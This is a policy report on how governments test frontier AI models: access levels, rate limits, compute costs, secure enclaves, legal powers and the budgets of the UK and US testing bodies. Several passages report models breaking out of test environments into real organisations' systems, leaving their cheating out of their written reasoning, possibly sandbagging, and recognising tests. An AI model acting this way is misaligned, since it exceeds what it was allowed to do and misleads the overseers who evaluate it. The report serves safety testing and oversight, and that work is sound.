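An API with higher limits gives testers the same model but accepts far more requests, so they can look for rare failures and run long agent tasks. Ideally, testers get this access before release. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and Charnock and colleagues warn that ordinary rate limits can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. The developer gives up chip time it could sell and, before release, risks a leak about an unannounced product. Testers also need the developer to keep the tested version available after an update replaces it, so that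 the test can be repeated.

To find out what a model can do, testers need a version with reduced safeguards. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, and can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Testing this version shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. If the helpful-only model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the public version solves five, the safeguards are blocking most of the model's hacking ability, and a new jailbreak could make that ability available to attackers.

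The developer's risk is much higher here. A dishonest tester could use the model for a real cyberattack, and a leaked report on how to get past the classifiers would help other attackers. Accidents can happen too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test in July 2026. Even so, The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that US developers give the government's testers such versions. AISI also had one when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its Zero Energy network.

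Reading a model's full chain of thought helps testers work out whether a model that failed a task tried and got stuck, decided to refuse, or noticed that it was in a test. This evidence is incomplete, since AISI found that models' written reasoning often left out their cheating. A developer can hide or shorten the chain of thought, and may worry that a competitor could train its own model on leaked reasoning.

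Testers can learn more from log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, than from answers alone. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of picking the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question. A tester who sees only answers needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that option at least once. With log-probabilities, one request shows the 1%. This method works for short answers but much less well for an agent that takes 200 steps, because the result depends on the whole sequence. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which developers usually keep secret.

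Fine-tuning access lets testers train a copy of the model further, usually on the developer's servers. They can find out how much training it takes to remove the model's refusals, which matters most if customers can fine-tune the model too. They can also look for sandbagging, since a little training on good answers might bring out a hidden ability. An improvement doesn't prove sandbagging, though, because training can also teach the model something new. The risk for the developer is that fine-tuning creates a version without safeguards and shows testers how to make another.

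With the weights, testers can do all of this and also study activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs, and gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Gradients can speed up the search for jailbreaks. Activations might show that a model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Testers can also run the model on their own chips, where the developer cannot see the questions, slow down the requests or switch to a different version of the model. For continuous testing, this independence may matter as much as access to activations and gradients.

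Giving testers a copy of the weights also poses the greatest risk for the developer. Someone who steals the weights can keep the model permanently and remove its safeguards, so every public body with a copy becomes a target for spies. As a compromise, the developer can keep the weights and run the testers' analyses for them. The testers use a special API to request particular activations or a fine-tuning run, and receive only the results. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access, and it looks like the most realistic way to study the inside of a leading closed model.

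Information about the model can be as useful as access to it. Testers who know what was in the training data can check whether it included their questions. If the developer shares its own test results, testers can concentrate on what those tests left out. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff and see records of safety decisions, because some risks come from how a company uses a model internally.

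Some tests need only limited access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that sending prompts and reading answers may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in ability needs log-probabilities or some activations, and an exceptional advance needs full access. But testers often can't tell how large the jump is until they test the model. A sensible agreement would give them a helpful-only version and visible reasoning at the start, and let them ask for more if the first results were worrying.

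### Days instead of weeks, on a shared connection

Public and independent testers often get less access than they need. Axios reported in July 2026 that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single API endpoint (one address for their requests) with other testers, and its rate limit was so low that they soon used up their allowance. Some test windows were already short in 2025, when AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

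The earlier hacking test can use up to 39 billion tokens. The table shows how long it would take under different assumed rate limits if testers used their whole allowance day and night.

| Tokens per minute | Time for 39 billion tokens | Share finished in five days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 million | 5 days | 100% |
| 2 million | 13.5 days | 37% |
| 1 million | 27 days | 18% |
| 500,000 | 54 days | 9% |
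| 100,000 | 271 days | 2% |

If four groups share an endpoint with a cap of two million tokens a minute, each gets 500,000 on average. A test that one group could finish in two weeks working alone then takes almost eight. In a five-day window, each group can use 3.6 billion tokens, enough for 72 attempts at the full 50 million tokens each, which is too few to try each of the 78 tasks once.

Under such a cap, testers would again do better to start with short attempts. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the whole suite takes at most 65 hours and leaves 1.65 billion tokens for 33 full-length attempts at the hardest tasks. The testers would have a rough result for the whole suite and some evidence about how much a larger token budget improves results, but they could not say with any confidence what the model is unable to do.

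The delay depends heavily on which tokens the cap counts. In the 200-step example, only 200,000 of the 20 million tokens are new. If the developer counts only new text, the 39-billion-token test counts as 390 million tokens, and a cap of 500,000 tokens a minute delays it by only 13 hours. Testers should negotiate which tokens the cap counts as well as its size.

Testing can be slow even without caps. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Testers with five days could run many such attempts at once, but only two rounds in sequence, so a setup error in the first round would leave them with one. A longer window lets testers fix mistakes and design tests for the particular model. It also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep the window short.

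Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited API access because the arrangement is voluntary. Testers depend on companies for access and so "have to stay on their good side". This seems right, and it also gives a group that fears losing access to the next model a reason to write a gentler report on the current one.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is the wrong goal because a misaligned model could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument. Earlier access would also make testing less rushed, since testers could set everything up on an unfinished version and use the last few days to check the final one. They would still have to repeat the most important tests on the final version, because later training can add abilities.

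### How both sides can keep their secrets

Testing has to protect both the developer's weights and the government's questions. An ordinary API keeps the weights safe but sends every question to the developer's servers. The government could keep its questions private if the developer handed over the weights, but that would put the model at risk.

A secure enclave can protect both. It is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is running inside. A test could work like this:

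1. The developer and the testers agree on a program to run the test and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The hardware produces a signed proof that it is running exactly this program.
3. Both sides check the proof. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the testers send in their encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

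Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and they expect that such tools must become more efficient at large computations before testers can rely on them at scale. In agent tests, testers also need the logs to check for cheating, but full logs contain reasoning that the developer may want to keep private. For now, enclaves seem better suited to lists of questions than to long hacking tasks.

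Testing on the developer's premises needs no new technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Other industries already use escorts, background checks, document rooms and accounts that expire automatically. These precautions take up the developer's staff time, and a test that must be rerun after every update would need a permanent team on site. The developer also controls the building and the network, so this arrangement protects the model better than the test questions.

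The US testing centre, then called CAISI, can test models in classified environments under its agreements with developers, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Testers in those environments can use secret knowledge about weapons or military networks. But secure government networks are usually cut off from the internet, so the model probably has to run on machines inside them, and the developer has to trust the government with the model's weights. Outsiders also cannot check classified results. A government could reduce this problem by running a second, unclassified set of tests and publishing those scores.

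Testers who have to use the developer's API can ask the company not to record their prompts, but they would have trouble confirming that it had complied. After release, they can check whether the company gave them the right model by putting 1,000 harmless questions to it through both an ordinary customer account and the official test endpoint. If the model gets about 60% right, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the two versions or their settings differ.

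### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

AISI has tested leading models since 2023. It has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Giving it that power would take legislation.

The American system is voluntary too. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test models before and after release, as continuous testing requires. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Decoder reports that CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

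In June, President Trump added a second route to access with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, several agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

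The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days is still within the framework. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. At one million tokens a minute, the 39-billion-token hacking test would just fit into 30 days, but the order sets no minimum speed. The order also does not cover every danger, since a model that was alarmingly good at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. It rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

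*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the voluntary framework in early August. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

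The European Union can legally demand access under Article 92 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Under the terms set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model either to check whether the developer is obeying the law, when the information it has supplied is not enough to show this, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. Developers that refuse access face fines.

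The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows the Commission to ask for an API, the source code, the weights, or the same access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed, and it can make the developer switch off logging to keep the evaluation confidential. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

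On paper, these rules solve most of the problems that testers described to Axios. But Article 92 is designed for investigations. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states first, and each request for access has to state its legal basis and reasons. That would be a slow way to run the same suite on 60 models a year, and the article does not mention testing before release. American and British testers could still copy the list of conditions into their voluntary agreements, where a promised number of tokens per minute would be more useful than a general promise of cooperation.

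### The American request to test first

Goodwill can be a fragile basis for access, as AISI found in September 2026, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

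Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. Two days before the story was published, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request applied to these three models. Since they were on the market, AISI could presumably still have used them as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on and the usual rate limits.

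The White House's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is partly reasonable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to everyone who has not fixed them yet, and each organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak. The request also fits the sequence in Executive Order 14409, in which the government gets access to a model before other trusted partners do. But if British testers must wait while American agencies test a model for 30 days, and the developer releases it on day 31, they cannot test it before release. Both countries could test before release if they worked at the same time and the developer provided enough capacity.

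The administration reversed its decision after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers are again allowed to give AISI early access. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which shows that OpenAI was again giving it more access than a customer would get, but not that every developer has resumed sharing its models before release.

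A law that gave AISI the right to demand access might not have prevented the gap. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. If the US forbade a company to share a model that the UK or the EU had ordered it to share, the company could not obey both. Other governments that want to test American models before release therefore need an understanding with the US government as well as with the developers.

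American companies have since promised more outside scrutiny. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published commitments do not specify what access they will get. An auditor who gets a few days on a shared endpoint will have the same trouble as the testers who spoke to Axios in July.

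## Should a government buy model use, rent chips or own a machine?

A government that wants to test both closed and open-weight models will probably need model use for the closed ones and chips to run the open-weight ones. It can get these by paying for API use, accepting free use or credits from developers, renting chips from a cloud company, or reserving a share of a public supercomputer.

| | Paid API use | Free use from developers | Rented chips | Share of a public machine |
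|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Per token, nothing when idle | No bill | Per GPU-hour, busy or idle | Large sum up front, then power and staff |
| Speed at peak demand | Depends on rate limits | Developer decides | Good if booked in time | Immediate if other users must make way |
| Secrecy | Whoever runs the model receives the questions | Developer receives the questions | Questions stay on rented machines | Questions stay on public machines |
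| Independence | Fair | Weakest | Good | Strongest |
| Models | Closed, and open-weight models that a company hosts | That developer's, sometimes before release | Open-weight | Open-weight |

### Paying for tokens or getting them free

For short tests, paid API use is by far the cheapest option. The earlier 1,000-question test used ten million tokens, which cost $100 at $10 per million. Testers don't have to set up any machines, and they stop paying when the test ends.

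The main disadvantage of buying model use through a developer's API is that the developer can see the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A tester who sent it through the API would show the developer how to break into software that other people use.

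Free use would save $39,000 to $390,000 per model on the long hacking test. Developers can also offer things ordinary customers can't buy. AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

But a developer that gives away tokens also decides how many testers get. Because a small token budget shortens the measured time horizon, the developer could make its model look much less dangerous without falsifying anything. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so it could do little if a company reduced its allowance. Testers could limit this problem by accepting the special access but paying for the tokens themselves, although they would still depend on the developer's rate limits.

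### Hosting a model with a trillion parameters

Testers can run an open-weight model without going through its developer, but to run it at a useful speed they need enough chips to hold its parameters in memory. At one byte each, a trillion parameters fill about 1,000 GB. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone need 13 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, which makes 16 chips a practical minimum. Together they have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the text the model is working on.

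The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also gives 16 chips as the minimum. That figure is for chips with more memory than the H100 and documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

Two weeks on 16 chips take

16 × 24 × 14 = 5,376 GPU-hours

At the $2.50 an hour assumed so far, that costs about $13,400, but current prices are higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53. The $2.74 in its title comes from an index of completed rentals. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists a price of $5.97 for H100s that customers book ahead from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

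| H100 price | Per GPU-hour | 16 chips for two weeks | 32 chips for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed so far | $2.50 | $13,400 | $26,900 |
| Completed rentals | $2.74 | $14,700 | $29,500 |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 | $19,000 | $38,000 |
| AWS, booked ahead | $5.97 | $32,100 | $64,200 |

The last column is there because the largest open-weight models no longer fit on 16 H100s. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each have 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

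At one byte per parameter, K3 would fill 2,800 GB. Moonshot stores most of the model's parameters in about half a byte each, so the files total 1,561 GB. The cloud company Hyperstack got the model running on 32 H100s on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released the weights. It priced all 32 chips together at $64 an hour, or $21,500 for two weeks.

Newer chips have more memory, so testers need fewer of them. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a program for running models, lists 32 H100s, 16 H200s, 16 B200s or eight B300s. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists 32 H200s, twice as many, probably because its setup is designed for speed as well as for fitting the model in memory. Using fewer chips doesn't always lower the bill. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists B200s at $10.58 an hour each, so 16 of them would cost $56,900 for two weeks. That rate is for chips in a 72-chip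 system, and a tester who had to rent the whole system would pay $256,000.

Testing a model quickly can take more chips than loading it. At the 1,250 tokens per second per chip assumed earlier for agents, 16 chips would need 23 days to process the hacking test's 39 billion tokens. Loading a second copy of the model on another 16 chips would cut that to 11 days. A very large model could well be slower.

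Whether renting chips is cheaper than paying for an API depends mostly on how busy the chips are. At $2.74 an hour and the same speed, a million tokens cost about 61 cents if the chips are always in use, and $6.10 if they are in use a tenth of the time. Testers who only want to ask K3 a few thousand harmless questions should pay a company that already hosts it.

### Getting the chips in time

A government can only rent chips on the day a model is released if the cloud company has some left. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had chips would not give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

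Testers can instead book chips ahead. AWS sells blocks of one day to several weeks, which customers can reserve up to eight weeks in advance, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Customers pay in full when they book. This would suit a test with a known date, but developers rarely give outsiders eight weeks' notice. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), so a tester who reacted at once had 11 days to find 32 chips.

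Owning chips would not have helped test K3 before its weights came out on 27 July either. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment around the fourth week of July, apparently before the weights were out, which found that K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. If so, they must have used an API or received an early copy. A public tester therefore needs an API budget for the first days, even for open-weight models.

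A year-long contract removes the need to guess dates. At the March rate of $2.35, 16 H100s cost $329,000 for a year. Booking them for 12 separate fortnights at AWS's booked-ahead rate costs $385,000, so a tester who expects to host a model about once a month might as well keep the chips all year. At the October index price of $2.74, the same 12 fortnights cost $177,000, but the tester risks finding no chips available. For a government, paying the extra $152,000 a year for a contract to avoid that risk seems reasonable, particularly since the chips have other uses between releases.

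### What else testers can do with chips

Grading is the most obvious use. If testers run an open-weight grader on their own chips, the secret questions and answers stay in the building, and nobody can swap in another version of the grader partway through a year of comparisons. Testers can also use the chips to search logs for cheating. Reading the 2.5 billion tokens in HAL's logs once would take about 560 GPU-hours at the agent speed used above, and would cost about $1,500 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

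Simulated networks mostly need ordinary processors, and a supercomputer built for AI may have the wrong kind. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main machine in the UK's public AI Research Resource, uses Nvidia GH200 chips, which combine a GPU with an Arm processor. Company networks usually run software written for Intel-type processors, so a realistic copy of a company network would need separate servers, preferably in the same facility so that the model's commands don't have to cross the internet.

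Fine-tuning shows what a determined user could turn an open-weight model into. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This safeguard worked, but fine-tuning could undo it in some cases. Only querying the original models would not have revealed this weakness.

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running a model, because the chips also have to hold the planned changes to each parameter and a record of earlier changes. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16,000 GB, or 200 H100s, before any working space. Using 200 chips for a week takes 33,600 GPU-hours, which costs about $92,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Lighter methods train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, so they need little more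 memory than hosting does. Testers would normally start with those, as most attackers would.

Studying a model's internals takes less chip time but a lot of storage. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer produces 7,000 numbers per token, stored in two bytes each. Saving all these activations takes 840 kilobytes per token, or 840 GB for a million tokens. Researchers therefore save activations from only a few layers, or analyse them as the model runs. They also need control of the software that runs the model, which an ordinary API doesn't give them.

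### A share of a public supercomputer

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. A government notice, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gives it 5,444 GPUs, and later official figures give 5,448. At 5,444, the most it can supply in a year is

5,444 × 24 × 365 = 47.7 million GPU-hours

Spread over five years of constant use, the £225 million comes to about £0.94 per GPU-hour, or $1.25 at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. That is less than half the $2.74 rental price, but it excludes electricity, repairs and staff. Even without those costs, renting would be cheaper if the machine were busy less than about 46% of the time. The 77 chips needed for the busiest fortnight would have no new model to test for most of the year, so a government should not build a machine just for release-day testing. A share of a large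 machine makes more sense, because other researchers can use the chips between releases.

The share could be small, since those 77 chips are 1.4% of Isambard-AI. Reserving them all year takes about 675,000 GPU-hours. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals from the UK's public research funder, lets a single research project apply for up to 1.4 million GPU-hours.

Even so, testers would compete with many other users. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that a government fund for start-ups received over 200 applications in three months, asking for more than 67 million GPU-hours. That is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Applicants may ask for more than they need, and the fund will turn many down. But the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says each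 company accepted can receive up to a million GPU-hours. At that maximum, 48 companies would use the entire machine for a year.

The fund announced in June that it was doubling the start-ups' allocation. Two months earlier, the technology minister had told Parliament in a written answer that Isambard-AI's capacity had not changed since its launch (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Unless the government has added chips since then, the extra hours have to come from the machine's other users. After its first year, it already had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users.

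Ordinary research calls are a poor way to get chips for release-day testing. UKRI awards time for projects of six or 12 months and doesn't accept requests to delay the start significantly. The minimum request is 50,000 GPU-hours, nine times what it takes to host a trillion-parameter model for two weeks. Applicants review each other's proposals, so a tester would have to describe its plans to other applicants. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and may choose partly at random among the good ones. This is fair to scientists, who can usually wait for the next call, but a tester who loses the draw can't ask a developer to delay a release by six months. The call's priorities are also scientific fields such as fusion and medicine, and don't include safety testing.

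A faster call would help only a little. In summer 2025, the government opened its launch call for Isambard-AI for one week, promised rapid decisions and included national security among the subjects. Even on that schedule, applications and a decision would take up most or all of the 11 days between K3's announcement and the release of its weights.

One rule in the UKRI call would suit testers much better. UKRI and the technology department can pause other users' access for "urgent national requirements", and they promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A standing agreement could apply this rule to major model releases. Testers would get, for example, 77 chips within a day, and the researchers using them would get their hours back later. Those researchers would need to save their work regularly so that an interruption didn't destroy it, which seems a modest burden because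 the testers would take only 1.4% of the machine.

### Keeping the tested model inside the facility

A test facility also has to keep the model from reaching anyone outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found that three versions of Claude had gained access to three outside organisations' systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorized 'real-world' access during testing*. The tests were supposed to be cut off from real systems, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a few days earlier.

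AISI's own incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given models internet access and switched off some safety filters, because a real attacker would have the same tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking task, a model had acted against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

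These incidents call for different precautions. A facility can prevent the first kind by blocking every unapproved outside connection and checking the block before each test. Earlier in July, AISI had described using AI models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search would not have prevented AISI's incident, because the connection was intentional. For the second kind, testers have to decide whether a task needs the internet or local copies of websites and software would do.

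According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded to the incident by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor runs as they happened and reconsidering how it designs its tests. Several teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident. If 12 frontier models came out each year, about two would be released during a pause of that length.

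The way a government gets its compute affects how well it can seal the facility. An open-weight model can run inside with no outside connection, but a closed model needs a connection to the developer's API. Testers can put that connection on a separate machine that relays messages, while the simulated network where the model's commands run has no route out. On a shared supercomputer, testers also need their own network, storage and log-ins, since a model that escaped its sandbox could otherwise reach the work of thousands of researchers.

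AISI hasn't published what its changes cost, so these figures are rough estimates. If a second model monitored the long hacking test and read each new token once, it would read about 390 million tokens, which would take 87 GPU-hours and cost about $240. If it reread the whole record at every step, it would process 39 billion tokens and cost about $24,000, as much as the test itself. A sensible monitor would read each step once and look back only when something seemed wrong.

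Keeping one security engineer on duty day and night for two weeks would cost $33,600 (336 hours at an assumed $100 an hour), more than twice the $14,700 it costs to rent 16 chips for the same period. Year-round cover would cost $876,000. Testers could reduce this by running the riskiest tests only in working hours, but an attempt on AISI's hardest network can last almost two days, so they would have to pause each attempt overnight or rely on an automatic system to stop it. AISI's security team needed about an hour to contain the July incident after noticing it, and a model can send many commands in that time.

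## What have governments provided so far?

The British government gives its testing institute about eight times as much money as the American government gives its own, and has promised the institute a share of the country's public AI computers. But part of what officials in both countries have announced does not exist yet. They have published budgets and plans, but much less about the computing power that testers use.

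### Britain's £66 million

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. It can also draw on more than £15 million for research grants. The web page with these figures is undated and may be out of date, since it names an interim director and AISI had a chief executive by the end of 2026. The £66 million is probably still about right, because ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

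AISI's budget is enough for a testing programme of the size estimated earlier. Running a full suite on 60 models a year and a long hacking test on 12 of them, with retests, came to $4.3 million to $14.1 million, or 5 to 16% of the budget. A much more ambitious programme, with more models, larger token budgets and long tests in four fields, would strain the budget, because even the low estimate of its cost was $32 million, over a third of the total.

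AISI's money also pays for work other than testing, such as research on how to make models behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and how AI could influence people's views. Staff are expensive too. IFP, the American think tank, assumes one technical expert at the American centre costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, AISI's 100 technical staff would cost $35 million a year, though British salaries are probably lower.

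### The £1.5 billion of shared machines

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the UK's public AI computers (the AI Research Resource) and the national programme to build an exascale supercomputer, which can perform at least a quintillion calculations a second. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines AISI shares with many other users, so AISI can't spend it on anything else.

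Some of these machines may not be running yet. Isambard-AI, the main one in use, cost £225 million, or 15% of the total. The government paused funding for the exascale programme, according to *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) by techUK, a trade body for technology companies. The government then committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it plans to open in 2027 for scientific modelling as well as AI. AISI gives no breakdown of its £1.5 billion, but if the Edinburgh machine is included, up to half of the total is still to come.

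The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) includes the Edinburgh plan and commits over £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The government does not expect its yearly investment to pass £300 million until 2029, so much of the new capacity will probably arrive late in the decade.

Action 5 of the Roadmap, which matters most for testing, guarantees "dedicated compute access" for AISI and for Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies. Each gets its own track, separate from those for general users and large scientific projects, and decides how to use its capacity. AISI is to use its track to evaluate models, attack their safeguards and analyse risks.

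With its own track, AISI should not have to enter the public research funder's slow competitions. When a new open-weight model is released, AISI could decide that same day to host it.

However, Action 5 doesn't give an amount. When the Roadmap came out, techUK wrote that "more detail is needed" on the new way of allocating compute, including AISI's share. A track with no guaranteed minimum may only be a separate way to request the same chips, and other users are asking for more of them.

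Even a small fixed share of the government's compute would be useful to AISI. One percent of the 420 exaFLOPS planned for 2030 is 4.2 exaFLOPS, a fifth of the AI Research Resource's 2025 capacity. A fifth of Isambard-AI is about 1,090 GPUs, 14 times the 77 that would have covered the busiest fortnight of hacking tests in the earlier illustration. But one percent of the 2025 capacity would be only about 54 GPUs, fewer than those 77, so AISI's share matters more now than it will if the government builds all the planned capacity.

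### How much of it does AISI use?

Neither AISI's page nor the Roadmap gives AISI's compute use in GPU-hours. AISI's published tests offer only a rough idea, because most of the leading models it examines are closed and run on their developers' chips. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, used about $2,000 of OpenAI's computing power when it broke into the Zero Energy network 12 times, so more time on Isambard-AI would not have let AISI run another attempt.

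The public machines are useful for open-weight models, grading and research such as AISI's study of protein models. To test closed models, AISI needs money for tokens and a developer willing to process them quickly. The most capable models have mostly been closed, so AISI is less well equipped to test them than one might assume from the £1.5 billion.

The UK government also plans to rent cloud capacity alongside its supercomputers, partly to handle sudden increases in demand and to run finished models (inference). This capacity would suit release-day testing, but in July 2025 the government had not yet started buying it. At that time, it also admitted that its existing research computers were routinely oversubscribed and that most would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

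### The American centre's $10 million

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year (October 2025 to September 2026). Its parent agency, NIST, received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI's allocation was therefore at most about half a percent of NIST's budget and less than a fifth of its AI funding. The dollar amounts come from an April 2026 letter in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked Congress for more (ARI, 2026).

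The centre's whole appropriation would pay for 28 technical experts at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, leaving nothing for compute.

The centre has also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP puts the centre's total for 2026 at about $15 million. The government intended the loan partly for creating evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards, and it is one of the few sums officials have set aside specifically for this work. The loan covers only those two years, so if the appropriation stays at $10 million, the centre's budget will fall by a third in 2027.

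NIST planned to prevent that. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two of the agency's officials, showed the centre's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The centre would use the money to lead American testing for hacking, chemical and biological threats, examine leading Chinese models and track AI progress. IFP puts the request at $27 million and notes that officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed how fast hacking abilities were improving.

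The increase is only a proposal, and the president's request would cut the total budget for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so other programmes would have to shrink. A House draft would give the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million, and the presentation has no separate House figure for the centre. In June the House and Senate still had to agree on a final budget. On 8 November, more than five weeks into the new financial year, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

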